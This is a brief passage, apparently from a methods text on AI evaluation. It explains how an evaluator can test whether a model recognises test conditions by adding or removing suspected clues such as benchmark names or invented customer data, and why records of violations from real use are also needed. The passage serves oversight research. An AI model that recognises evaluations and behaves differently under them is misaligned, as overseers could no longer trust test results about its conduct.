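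The evaluator usually doesn't know r, but can add recognition to the crossed design as another condition. To do this, the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without a suspected clue, such as a benchmark's name or obviously invented customer data, and compares the violations. A difference shows that the clue affects behaviour. Even if there is no difference, the model may be responding to a clue that appears in both versions, so the evaluator also needs records of violations from real use.
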